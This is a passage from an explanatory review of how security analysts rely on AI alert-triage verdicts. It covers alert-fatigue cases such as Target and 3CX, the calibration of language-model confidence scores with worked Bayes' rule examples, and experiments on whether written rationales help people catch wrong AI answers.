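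Analysts in a SOC could be more tempted to ignore alerts than the students were. Investigating a ticket takes minutes and can give an ambiguous result, whereas the students' check was quick and always right. Flagged alerts may also be true far less than 10% of the time. But deciding on alerts is an analyst's main job, and a missed attack matters more than a few lost points. The experiments suggest that workload causes people to ignore alerts, but they can't show how many alerts analysts will ignore.

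There is little evidence from security itself on whether false alarms lead analysts to disregard correct ones. *Cry Wolf* (Roden, 2020) describes the software used in the impossible-travel experiment, which found no clear loss of detection when more alarms were false. But the volunteers got no feedback, so they had little chance to learn to distrust the alarms. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) notes that researchers still dispute whether the effect exists for weather warnings, and cites an experiment that found no evidence that reducing false alarms significantly increases compliance.

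### Target, 2013

Criminals stole details of about 40 million payment cards from the US retailer Target in late 2013, along with personal information on up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports and outside analyses. The committee staff acknowledged that the full story might have to wait for Target's own forensic investigation.

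According to the staff report, Target's Symantec antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server around 28 November. On 30 November, the attackers installed malware on the same server to move the stolen data out, and updated it twice, around 2 and 3 December. Target's FireEye detection system raised an urgent alert at each installation. Data began leaving the network on 2 December, but company officials testified that they didn't know about the breach until the Department of Justice contacted them on 12 December.

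According to a press account quoted in Schneier's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, Target later found the FireEye alerts in its logs, and they had come before the card data was transferred out of the network, early enough to matter.

It is much less clear why nobody stopped the attack. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) cites a Reuters report in which outside experts said it was understandable that staff might ignore such alerts. Two of them said most FireEye customers turned off its automatic malware deletion because it was known for flagging harmless data. Target's team had also turned it off. But the experts were describing the product and its other customers, so their comments don't establish what Target's analysts thought.

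People still cite the case as an example of alert fatigue. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), a paper on triage with language models, uses it to illustrate the danger of too many irrelevant alerts. That may be what happened, but the staff report's timeline does not establish how often earlier FireEye alerts had been false or whether someone judged these alerts to be false as well. Both facts are needed to call it a cry-wolf case. Analysts might equally have overlooked the alerts or underestimated their urgency.

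The breach at another retailer, Neiman Marcus, fits the cry-wolf explanation better. *Target ignored its own warning system* reports second-hand that Neiman Marcus staff ignored almost 60,000 alarms because they viewed them as false positives.

### 3CX, 2023

In March 2023, attackers compromised the desktop app of 3CX, a supplier of internet phone software. *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious* (Goodin, 2023) reports that the company had more than 600,000 customer organisations. The security company SentinelOne (2023) says it saw a spike in detections of the app from 22 March. SentinelOne's software detected the app by its behaviour and, by default, blocked and quarantined the installer.

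That same day, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether other people's antivirus products were raising the same alert. Goodin reports that 3CX's support team knew about the detections but took no action for a week. WA SOC's *3CX Active Intrusion Campaign* (2023), a Western Australian government advisory, later confirmed that attackers had modified the installer to deliver malware.

Only the supplier's reasons for dismissing the 3CX alert are on record. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) quotes an email from 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, to The Register. He said that 3CX had checked the app on VirusTotal, got the all-clear, and so considered the alert a false positive. He wrote that such alerts were "not unusual for VoIP apps" and that a second check a few days later gave the same result. He was defending his company after the event, so his account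 may be too favourable to it.

If the account is accurate, 3CX, like Manzey and colleagues' students, checked the alarm rather than simply ignoring it. But a file scan couldn't settle whether the alarm was correct, because it can easily miss new malware that behavioural detection catches. Suppose that 1% of detections on phone apps are real attacks, and that a scan comes back clean for 99% of harmless apps and 80% of newly compromised ones. A clean scan then lowers the chance of an attack only from 1% to 0.8%. If the scan missed just 10% of compromised apps, the chance would fall to 0.1%. Repeating the scan adds little, because whatever hid the malware the first time will probably hide it again.

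Some analysts at other companies may have made the same mistake by dismissing the alert or telling their software to allow the app, but the reports above don't document their decisions. The forum question shows only that one customer was unsure and looked for a second opinion. Advice can also spread the harm in such cases, since a customer who hears that the supplier considers an alert false has what looks like good evidence for closing it.

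### When it is right to reject a verdict

Analysts have a good reason to reject a verdict when they have relevant information that the AI lacks. An analyst who closes an alert about a transfer because the customer has just bought the receiving company is correcting an error. Under-reliance, by contrast, is overriding a tool that is right, as some participants in Malamas and Koutras's study did.

*CORTEX* gives some idea of how much missing context matters. Wei and colleagues, several of whom work for the vendor Fluency Security, tested language models on alerts from working SOCs. A model that saw only the alert had a false-positive rate of 29.8%. The rate fell to 24.9% when the model could query logs and user records, and to 14.2% when several agents divided the work and made more queries. The paper defines the rate ambiguously and no analysts took part, so these figures can't show how often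 analysts would be right to reject a verdict. They do suggest that better access to local information would remove some, but far from all, of the need to reject verdicts.

The number of rejections is a poor measure of distrust, just as the agreement rate is a poor measure of calibration. In the example queue, 500 of the AI's 509 malicious verdicts are false. An analyst who rejects only those 500 disagrees with 98% of malicious verdicts, while one who rejects all 509 disagrees with 100% and misses every attack that the AI caught.

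The stated reason is more informative. "The customer bought that company last week" explains this particular transfer and would be less likely to come up if the transfer were theft. "VoIP apps often set this off" would be just as true if the app were compromised. It is a fair reason to start with a low estimate of the risk, but it doesn't help distinguish this alert from the others.

A justified rejection can also turn into a habit. Suppose an administrator's nightly script triggers the same "malicious" verdict 50 times, and the analyst correctly closes each alert. If an attacker then uses the administrator's account to run something similar, the analyst may close that alert for the same reason without checking whether it still applies.

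### Saying one thing and doing another

Surveys tend to show wide adoption of AI alongside distrust of it. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* describes a survey by Dropzone AI, the vendor whose agent the Cloud Security Alliance tested. In it, 39% of respondents said they used AI in full production, while 25% worried that incorrect AI investigations or actions would affect security. Of the respondents, 23% wanted AI that investigates from start to finish on its own, and 22% wanted the same with human approval. By contrast, analysts in Tilbury and Flowerday's survey showed little interest in arrangements between fully human and fully automated handling.

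Dropzone AI sells the kind of agent that many of its respondents said they wanted, and ITPro's article gives no sample size. The article also presents the results as the views of security leaders, who may never review alerts themselves. Their worry about incorrect investigations doesn't show how analysts treat a verdict after reviewing dozens that day.

Analysts' survey answers may not reveal how much they rely on an AI tool. In Skitka's study, students thought their aid was less accurate than it was, yet followed most of its wrong instructions. People can distrust a tool in general but see no reason to doubt a particular verdict, especially when checking it takes longer than clicking to agree. Surveys also usually ask about "AI" as a whole, so they can miss that an analyst doubts the tool when it labels an alert malicious but accepts its verdict when it labels one benign.

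Manzey and colleagues' experiments show that people can respond to alarms very differently while their beliefs about accuracy stay the same. In each experiment, the students with the least reliable alarms knew that only 10% were true, and they would probably have given similar answers to a questionnaire on the system's accuracy. They ignored most alarms when they couldn't check them, checked most when they could, and ignored most again when they had a third task to do.

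## Confidence scores on AI verdicts

An analyst who knows that only 10% of a system's alarms are true still can't tell which ones those are. A confidence score, such as "malicious, 90%", is meant to show how likely each verdict is to be right. Language models' scores are often too high, and even a score that was accurate in testing can be badly wrong in a queue where attacks are rarer. Experiments suggest that people respond to confidence scores, but their final decisions often get no better. None of the experiments below tested security analysts at work.

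### Where the number comes from

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If "malicious" gets a probability of 0.9 and "benign" gets 0.1, a program can use the 0.9 as the confidence score. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) lists two other common methods. The model can state its confidence in its written answer, or a program can run the model several times on the same alert and measure how often the answers agree. If 8 of 10 runs return "malicious", the confidence is 80%.

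Token probabilities work poorly as confidence scores when a model reasons before it answers. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026), Khanna, Nandan and colleagues at the security vendor CrowdStrike used data from a large SOC to train a model from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family to reason about alerts from Windows computers. Before the model produced its label, its reasoning usually already contained a conclusion that the activity was malicious or benign, so the label's probability was close to 1 whether the verdict was right or wrong.

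Some SOCs can't get token probabilities. Of the three commercial models compared in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), only OpenAI's GPT-4o provided them. A stated confidence is always available, but it is generated text and isn't guaranteed to match the model's accuracy. Measuring agreement across ten runs costs about ten times as much as a single run, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will still score 100%.

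The CrowdStrike team instead trained a second model, called a calibrator, to read the alert, the reasoning and the label and estimate the chance that the label was right. The training was essential because an untrained model doing the same job gave nearly every verdict a confidence of about 0.73, so its scores couldn't separate the reliable verdicts from the others.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose a SOC checks 100 verdicts against the truth and groups them by the confidence that the model stated:

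| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

A reliability diagram plots stated confidence along the bottom and the share of correct verdicts up the side. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points for 80% and 95% fall below it, so the model is overconfident.

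Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = (0.2 × 0) + (0.3 × 0.10) + (0.5 × 0.15) = 0.105

The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over individual verdicts, where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. For these 100 verdicts, it is about 0.205. Zero is the best possible value for both measures.

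*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) points out that the Brier score also reflects how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, while ECE doesn't. The model in the table was right 73% of the time overall. If it had stated 73% confidence for every verdict, its ECE would have been a perfect 0 and its Brier score would have been slightly better (0.197), but the scores wouldn't have helped an analyst decide which verdicts to doubt.

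Conversely, scores can be too high and still rank verdicts usefully, as in the table, where verdicts with higher confidence were right more often. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones well in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 models on general language tasks, despite a high ECE. An analyst can use such scores to decide which verdict to check first, but not to estimate how likely it is to be wrong.

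Neither measure is very useful on its own when attacks are rare. A model that labels every alert in the example queue benign with 99.9% confidence has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.001, but it misses every attack.

### How well calibrated the models are

*JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration on 1,500 emails, 49% of them phishing. It compared three language models, which output their confidence as text, with Jev 1.13, a TypeSafe AI model that returns only a decision and a confidence value.

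| System | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 79.7% | 0.159 | 0.170 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 78.9% | 0.162 | 0.176 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 76.2% | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.8% | 0.218 | 0.232 |

These are poor results. A system that gave every email a 49% chance of being phishing would have a Brier score of 0.25, which is only slightly worse than Llama 4 Maverick's. But the systems received only details such as the sender, the subject line and a count of spelling errors, not the message itself. The emails also came from one public dataset with undocumented labelling, and each system was run only once. Models given the whole email might do better.

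In this test, the more accurate systems were also better calibrated, but that isn't a general rule. *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Ganiuly and Smaiyl, 2025) tested older models, including GPT-4, and found that reliability varied independently of accuracy.

The CrowdStrike results are closer to a SOC's work. Analysts told the team they would be comfortable closing alerts automatically if 98% of the benign verdicts were right, so the team looked for a confidence cut-off that met this target. The cut-off gave 98.0% on two weeks of validation data but 90.8% on data from the following week, so wrong verdicts among the "high-confidence" benign ones rose from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 11. The equivalent figure for malicious verdicts barely changed (99.0% and 98.9%). Calibration therefore failed for the benign verdicts, which can hide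 an attack when they are wrong.

Adapting a model to a task can also damage its calibration. In the threat-intelligence tests, GPT-4o's ECE was between 0.13 and 0.28 when it extracted facts from reports. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) made the ECE worse for three of the four kinds of fact. When the model had to recall which vulnerabilities an attack group had exploited, its ECE rose from 0.15 to 0.91. GPT-4o is an old model now, but other models have the same problem. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of research on false statements by language models, reports that models are often well calibrated after their initial training but lose that calibration in the later training that shapes their behaviour.

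The best source of confidence scores is not settled. Token probabilities have a theoretical advantage because they come directly from the model's calculations. But *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tested models that screen online content, found that stated confidence was better calibrated for every model. The ECE of token probabilities ranged from 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B.

*Safety-Flag* also shows that an average ECE can mislead. Llama's ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones, because it confidently flagged a lot of harmless content. OLMo had the lowest average ECE among the ranked models but missed harmful content most often. An analyst can't apply this breakdown directly because it groups items by the true answer, which the analyst doesn't know yet. A SOC would learn more by measuring calibration separately for the AI's benign and malicious verdicts.

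### Correcting a score for the rarity of attacks

A score can be perfectly calibrated on test data and still be miscalibrated in a working queue. Bayes' rule can correct it, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and a prevalence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

In this form, the odds that an alert is an attack equal the prior odds (the prevalence, written as odds) multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the alert. Dividing the model's odds by the prior odds of the test data therefore leaves only the evidence. Multiplying by the prior odds of the working queue gives the corrected odds:

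new odds = old odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

Suppose a model labels an alert malicious with 90% confidence, which is odds of 9, and its scores were calibrated on data in which 20% of alerts were attacks, which is prior odds of 0.25. In the example queue, only 0.1% of alerts are attacks, so the prior odds are about 0.001. The adjusted odds that the alert is an attack are 9 × (0.001 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.036, which is a probability of about 3.5%.

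Test sets often contain even more attacks than that. In *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (2025), 70% of the test emails were phishing.

| Attacks in the data used for calibration | What "malicious, 90%" means in the example queue |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4% |
| 49% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 3.5% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

The same correction raises confidence in benign verdicts. With calibration data containing 20% attacks, "benign, 90%" becomes about 99.96% in the example queue. CrowdStrike's accuracy rates for a sample of its test data imply that about 60% of that sample was malicious. If the whole test set was similar, then at a prevalence of 0.1%, high-confidence malicious verdicts would be right only about 5–6% of the time instead of 98.9%, and high-confidence benign verdicts about 99.99% instead of 90.8%.

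Small differences between scores near 100% become large after the correction. If 20% of the calibration data were attacks, a score of 99% becomes 28% in the example queue, and 99.9% becomes 80%. A malicious verdict in that queue is more likely right than wrong only if its score is above about 99.6%. A screen that rounds scores to whole percentages may hide the differences that the analyst needs to see.

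The formula assumes that only the proportion of attacks differs between the test data and the SOC, and that attacks and harmless alerts each look the same in both. This often won't be true. A SOC whose harmless alerts include many unusual administrator scripts may get more high scores on harmless activity than the test data did, and correcting for prevalence won't fix that. The SOC would have to recalibrate on a very large number of its own labelled alerts, because 10,000 alerts may contain only ten attacks.

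A language model's stated confidence may never have been calibrated on any particular dataset, in which case there is no old prevalence to put into the formula.

### What the screen shows

An interface can show confidence as a number, a bar, a colour or a label such as "high". The designer also has to choose whether to show confidence in the verdict or the chance of an attack. "Benign, 90%" means a 10% chance of an attack, though it sounds reassuring. That chance is more than enough to justify escalation if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

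Colours and labels also require a choice of cut-offs. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes an interface that shows a calibrated chance of an attack, an uncertainty label and a recommendation to escalate or close. It assumes that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so it recommends escalation when the chance is at least 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or 9.1%. But it labels alerts "high uncertainty" only when the chance is between 45% and 55%. The interface would therefore label an alert with a 10% chance "low uncertainty", even though that chance is just above the escalation cut-off, where the analyst's own judgment matters most.

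The proposal also includes a safety rule that escalates every "high uncertainty" alert. With these settings, the rule has no effect, because an alert with a chance of 45% or more is already far above the 9.1% threshold.

The simulation used fixed rules in place of human analysts. These rules escalated alerts at a score of 70% for a poorly designed confidence display and 9.1% for the proposed one. With one type of classifier, missed attacks fell from 27,509 under the poor display to 77 under the proposed one, while false alarms rose from 7,681 to 18,007. Lowering the cut-off that far would greatly reduce misses even if the interface showed no confidence scores. The simulation supports choosing a cut-off by weighing the consequences of missed attacks against those of false alarms, which decision theory already recommends, but it can't show how people respond to a display.

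The paper gives only a protocol for an experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners, and lists the experiment as future work. Some of the description is in the past tense, as though the participants had already been recruited.

### Whether showing confidence helps

Experiments with real people are less encouraging. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), 72 online workers predicted whether people in census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They could then keep their prediction or use the AI's. Some also saw a well-calibrated confidence score, worded as the model being correct "N times out of 10" on similar people.

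Without the message, participants used the AI's prediction about equally often regardless of its confidence. With the message, they used it more when the AI's confidence was above 80%, as they should have, but their final predictions were no more accurate.

The likely reason is that the same cases were hard for both people and the AI. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate than they were at every confidence level. A low score therefore discouraged them from using a prediction that was still better than their own. When the score was high, they mostly agreed with the AI anyway, so seeing the score could do little to improve their decisions.

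A confidence score is more likely to help someone who knows things the AI doesn't, as analysts often do. The experiment tested this by withholding marital status from the AI in some conditions, which made no significant difference. The test was weak, though, because the AI's accuracy on held-out data fell only from 84% to 83%.

Miscalibrated scores can make an AI's advice less useful. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with an AI's help. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Compared with people who had the calibrated AI, those with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice 13 percentage points more often, and those with the underconfident AI rejected correct advice 10 points more often.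 The AI's help improved accuracy by 11.9 points when its confidence was calibrated, but by only about 7 points when its confidence was too high or too low.

Fewer than 30% of the people with a miscalibrated AI noticed the miscalibration. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants about it and gave them feedback on each answer during practice. About three-quarters then recognised the problem, and those with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often. But they also rejected correct advice more often, so their results didn't improve much. A SOC that warns its analysts about an overconfident tool could easily get the same outcome.

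People can learn to correct for a misleading score if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence, and told them the answer every time. Over 50 rounds, people with an overconfident AI improved from 55% to 87% accuracy. It was harder to learn that higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, and 44% of participants in that situation never really adapted.

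Those conditions were much more favourable than a SOC's. The AI was wrong half the time, so participants saw about 25 errors, while an analyst reviewing benign verdicts in the example queue would encounter one error in 9,491 verdicts and probably never find out about it. Participants also had a smaller correction to make. The overconfident AI was as likely to be right as wrong when it stated about 75% confidence, whereas malicious verdicts in the earlier example reach even odds at a stated confidence of about 99.6%.

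A simpler option is to give one figure for the tool's overall accuracy. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites an earlier finding that stated and observed accuracy affected trust more than the confidence score on each prediction did. But people may not follow the figure closely. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but accepting every answer would probably have raised it to about 76%. The analysts in Microsoft's trial also had overall accuracy figures, one for each kind of verdict, but such figures can't show which verdicts are wrong, and the analysts still accepted 46% of the false-benign ones.

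How much people respond to a confidence score seems to depend on the task. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, displayed confidence didn't strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a breast cancer study, low AI confidence reduced trust and agreement and slowed diagnosis. Slower decisions could be desirable in a SOC when a verdict is doubtful, as long as analysts have the time.

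### Why a calibrated score may not be enough

Li and Steyvers estimated that their participants initially treated a stated confidence of 50% as if it meant about 65%. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* tries to correct for such distortions with prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities and weigh gains and losses. Its method adjusts a calibrated score before people see it, and the paper reports that their decisions improved. A SOC using this method would deliberately show analysts a number that isn't the model's best estimate, which might be hard to defend once they found out.

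A high score can also make analysts more confident in their own judgment. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions higher when the AI's certainty was high, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. An analyst might treat this extra confidence as separate evidence, even though it came from the AI.

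The hardest problem arises when the analyst has information the AI lacks. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, describe two earlier user studies in which better calibration didn't produce better decisions. The theoretical explanation they describe is that a score can be right on average across all alerts but wrong for a group of alerts the analyst can recognise.

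Suppose an analyst knows when the IT department carries out maintenance, and the AI doesn't:

| | Alerts scored 60% | Alerts scored 80% |
|---|---|---|
| **During maintenance** | 10 of 20 are attacks (50%) | 4 of 20 are attacks (20%) |
| **At other times** | 50 of 80 are attacks (63%) | 76 of 80 are attacks (95%) |
| **All alerts** | 60 of 100 are attacks (60%) | 80 of 100 are attacks (80%) |

The 80% and 60% scores are both perfectly calibrated overall, but during maintenance an alert scored 80% is less likely to be an attack than one scored 60%. Perhaps this is because scheduled scans look so much like attacks that the AI gives them its higher scores. An analyst who lowers both scores a little during maintenance will still start with the alerts that are less likely to be attacks.

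The theory's proposed remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's own confidence. An analyst would record a judgment and a confidence level before seeing the AI's score, and the SOC would check how often the AI was right for each combination. This works only if analysts' confidence is informative, and there is modest evidence that it might be. Participants who sorted emails in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) were about 9 points more confident, on a scale of 0 to 100, when they were right than when they were wrong. But dividing the alerts into more groups leaves fewer attacks in each, so a SOC with ten attacks in 10,000 alerts could wait years for enough cases to calibrate every group.

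## Written explanations from language models

A language model can give a rationale, or written explanation, with its verdict. Unlike a confidence score, a rationale could give the analyst something to check. In most experiments, though, explanations make people more willing to accept an AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. The exceptions are mostly tasks where the explanation makes a mistake easy to see. Few studies involve security staff, and none of those below shows whether a rationale helps analysts catch a wrong verdict.

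### How a rationale can persuade without informing

An explanation helps an analyst judge a verdict only if it would read differently when the verdict is wrong. Language models write equally fluent prose for right and wrong answers, so an analyst can't use fluency to tell them apart, but may still find it convincing. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) asserts that fluent explanations make AI advice seem more credible, although it doesn't measure the effect.

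The model may also write its explanation after choosing its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) took a model's most likely answer to a multiple-choice question and then prompted the model again to explain that answer. Roughly half of the answers were wrong, and the models produced explanations for those too. This procedure does not ensure that the explanation reflects the calculation that chose the answer. An agent that reasons before it reaches a verdict may give a more faithful account, but any summary it writes afterwards for the analyst could have the same weakness.

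Rationales are also selective. An agent may retrieve hundreds of log lines and mention four, which will tend to be ones that fit the verdict. The SteamCleanup summary, for example, left out that no antivirus engine had flagged the server's IP address. A rationale can also be vague enough to fit many cases. In the Microsoft trial, Bono had to remove only obvious conflicts from the borrowed rationales, which suggests that much of their text wasn't specific to one message.

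### One wrong verdict, sentence by sentence

Suppose an attacker takes over a supplier's mailbox and sends a customer's accounts clerk a link to an "updated invoice". The link opens a copy of a sign-in page that collects passwords. The clerk reports the email, and the AI calls it benign with this six-sentence rationale:

| Sentence in the rationale | Can the analyst check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
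| "The email came from the supplier's own domain and passed authentication." | Yes, in the message headers | True |
| "The supplier has emailed this employee 14 times this year." | Yes, in the mail logs | True |
| "The link leads to the supplier's document portal." | Yes, by comparing the link's address with the supplier's | False |
| "The wording is typical of business correspondence." | No, because it gives no standard for "typical" | |
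| "The agent found no signs of malicious intent." | No, because it doesn't list what the agent searched for | |
| "The email is therefore safe." | No, because it only repeats the verdict | |

Three of the sentences are assertions that the analyst can't check. The other three can be checked, but only checking the one about the link reveals the error. An analyst who confirms the first two of these and stops will probably feel more certain of a wrong verdict.

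Bayes' rule shows why those two true sentences are such weak evidence. Suppose the email has a 10% chance of being phishing, and 95% of harmless emails and 80% of phishing emails pass authentication. If this one passes, the chance falls only to about 8.6%. Now suppose that 50% of phishing emails but only 1% of harmless ones link to a sign-in page on an unrelated domain. Finding such a link raises the chance from 10% to about 85%. An analyst therefore learns most by checking a sentence that would probably be false if the email were an attack.

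### What explanations do to acceptance

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Earlier studies had found that explanations helped, but the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as its users, on three datasets. The AI's help improved joint results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right.

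In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a more recent study of natural-language explanations, people followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper counts these results as a gain in appropriate reliance but warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

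How such a gain arises matters for security because, if most advice is right, anything that increases acceptance will raise a score that counts every decision equally. In the example queue, if rationales persuaded analysts to accept every benign verdict, the analysts would score 99.99% and the missed attack would remain undetected.

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, 301 people read answers from three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers scored these estimates by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own token probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The token probabilities therefore held useful information about the models'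 errors that the explanations mostly failed to convey.

A further experiment used prompts to vary the length of the explanations. Across models, the median length ranged from 64 to 115 words for long explanations and from 24 to 34 for short ones. The briefest version had no explanation, only the answer and how sure the model was. People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest version, so the extra text didn't help people spot errors.

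The wording strongly affected people's confidence, which fell when the model said "I am not sure" and rose when it said "I am sure." In the subset of cases where the wording matched the model's token probabilities, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers didn't become more accurate, though, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Analysts can usually investigate further, so wording that matches the model's probabilities might help them more.

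One recent experiment did find that explanations help people catch errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test:

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
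| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answers did worse than if they had accepted every one, while people who also saw the language model's explanations did clearly better than the AI alone. Persuasion does not easily explain this improvement, since it should have made people worse at recovering from wrong answers.

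The likely difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the passage. In a SOC, the relevant evidence may be in a log that neither the agent nor the analyst has opened.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. If reading an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, many people will skip both and accept the AI's answer. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

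In one experiment, online workers had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some workers also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

The highlighted route made no reliable difference to over-reliance on small and medium mazes (10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares). Small mazes were easy to solve without it. Large mazes (50 by 50) took a lot of effort to solve, and following the highlighted route took much less. On these mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

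Another group received the same routes in words, as a list such as "left, up, right". These written explanations didn't reduce over-reliance at any maze size, because readers had to trace each word onto the maze themselves. Similarly, an analyst who reads "the host contacted a rare domain after an unusual login" has to find the host, the domain and the login in separate tools.

At the other extreme, the researchers coloured the part of the route beyond the wall blue. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was small, but the result suggests that over-reliance isn't inevitable when the error is obvious. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for a correct maze than when they earned one cent.

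The argument can be put as a simple rule. If *q* is the chance that a verdict is wrong, *V* is the value of catching the error and *C* is the cost of a check that would reveal it, then checking is worthwhile when

*q* × *V* > *C*

In the mazes, *q* was 1 in 5, so checking was justified if catching an error was worth more than five times the effort of a check. For benign verdicts in the example queue, *q* is 1 in 9,491. If a check takes one minute, catching a missed attack has to be worth more than about 158 hours of an analyst's time to justify checking. If a better explanation cuts the check to five seconds, that threshold falls to about 13 hours.

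A serious breach could easily cost an organisation more than 158 hours of work. But analysts have to do every check themselves, while most of the harm from a missed threat falls on the organisation, so an analyst with a long queue may reasonably disagree that the checks are worth the time. Making checks easier reduces this conflict without requiring anyone to become more conscientious.

Errors were easier to spot in the mazes than in a language model's explanation, because a wall visibly blocked every wrong answer. The model can write a false sentence that looks like a true one. It can also write a rationale in which every sentence is true but the decisive log is missing, because the agent never retrieved it.

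Links to sources are the obvious way to make checking easier. *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes an interface that links each claim to its evidence, summarises an earlier experiment with language models. In that experiment, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. *Is That Clear?* (2026), apparently describing the same experiment, adds that both explanations and sources could make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. That could be a drawback in a SOC where analysts are supposed to send doubtful reports back to the agent.

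Cited sources can also lead people to accept wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model's help, and judged whether each source the model cited supported its answer. When a physician's first answer was wrong and the model's was right, physicians adopted the model's answer 77% of the time if they judged at least one source supportive, compared with 34% otherwise. When the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept their own answer only 35% of the time if they judged at least one source supportive, compared with 92% otherwise.

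The physicians made those judgments themselves, and someone already persuaded by an answer may be more inclined to find its source supportive, so the figures don't show that the citations caused the difference. Still, the 35% suggests that people can look at a source, decide it supports a wrong answer, and give up a right one.

### Experiments and interviews with security staff

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation during triage. Her 24 participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background. Each person judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each display:

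- a confidence display, with bars and colours
- a rationale of two or three sentences
- a counterfactual, which states what would have changed the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a threat list
- a hybrid, with a confidence bar and a rationale that people could open

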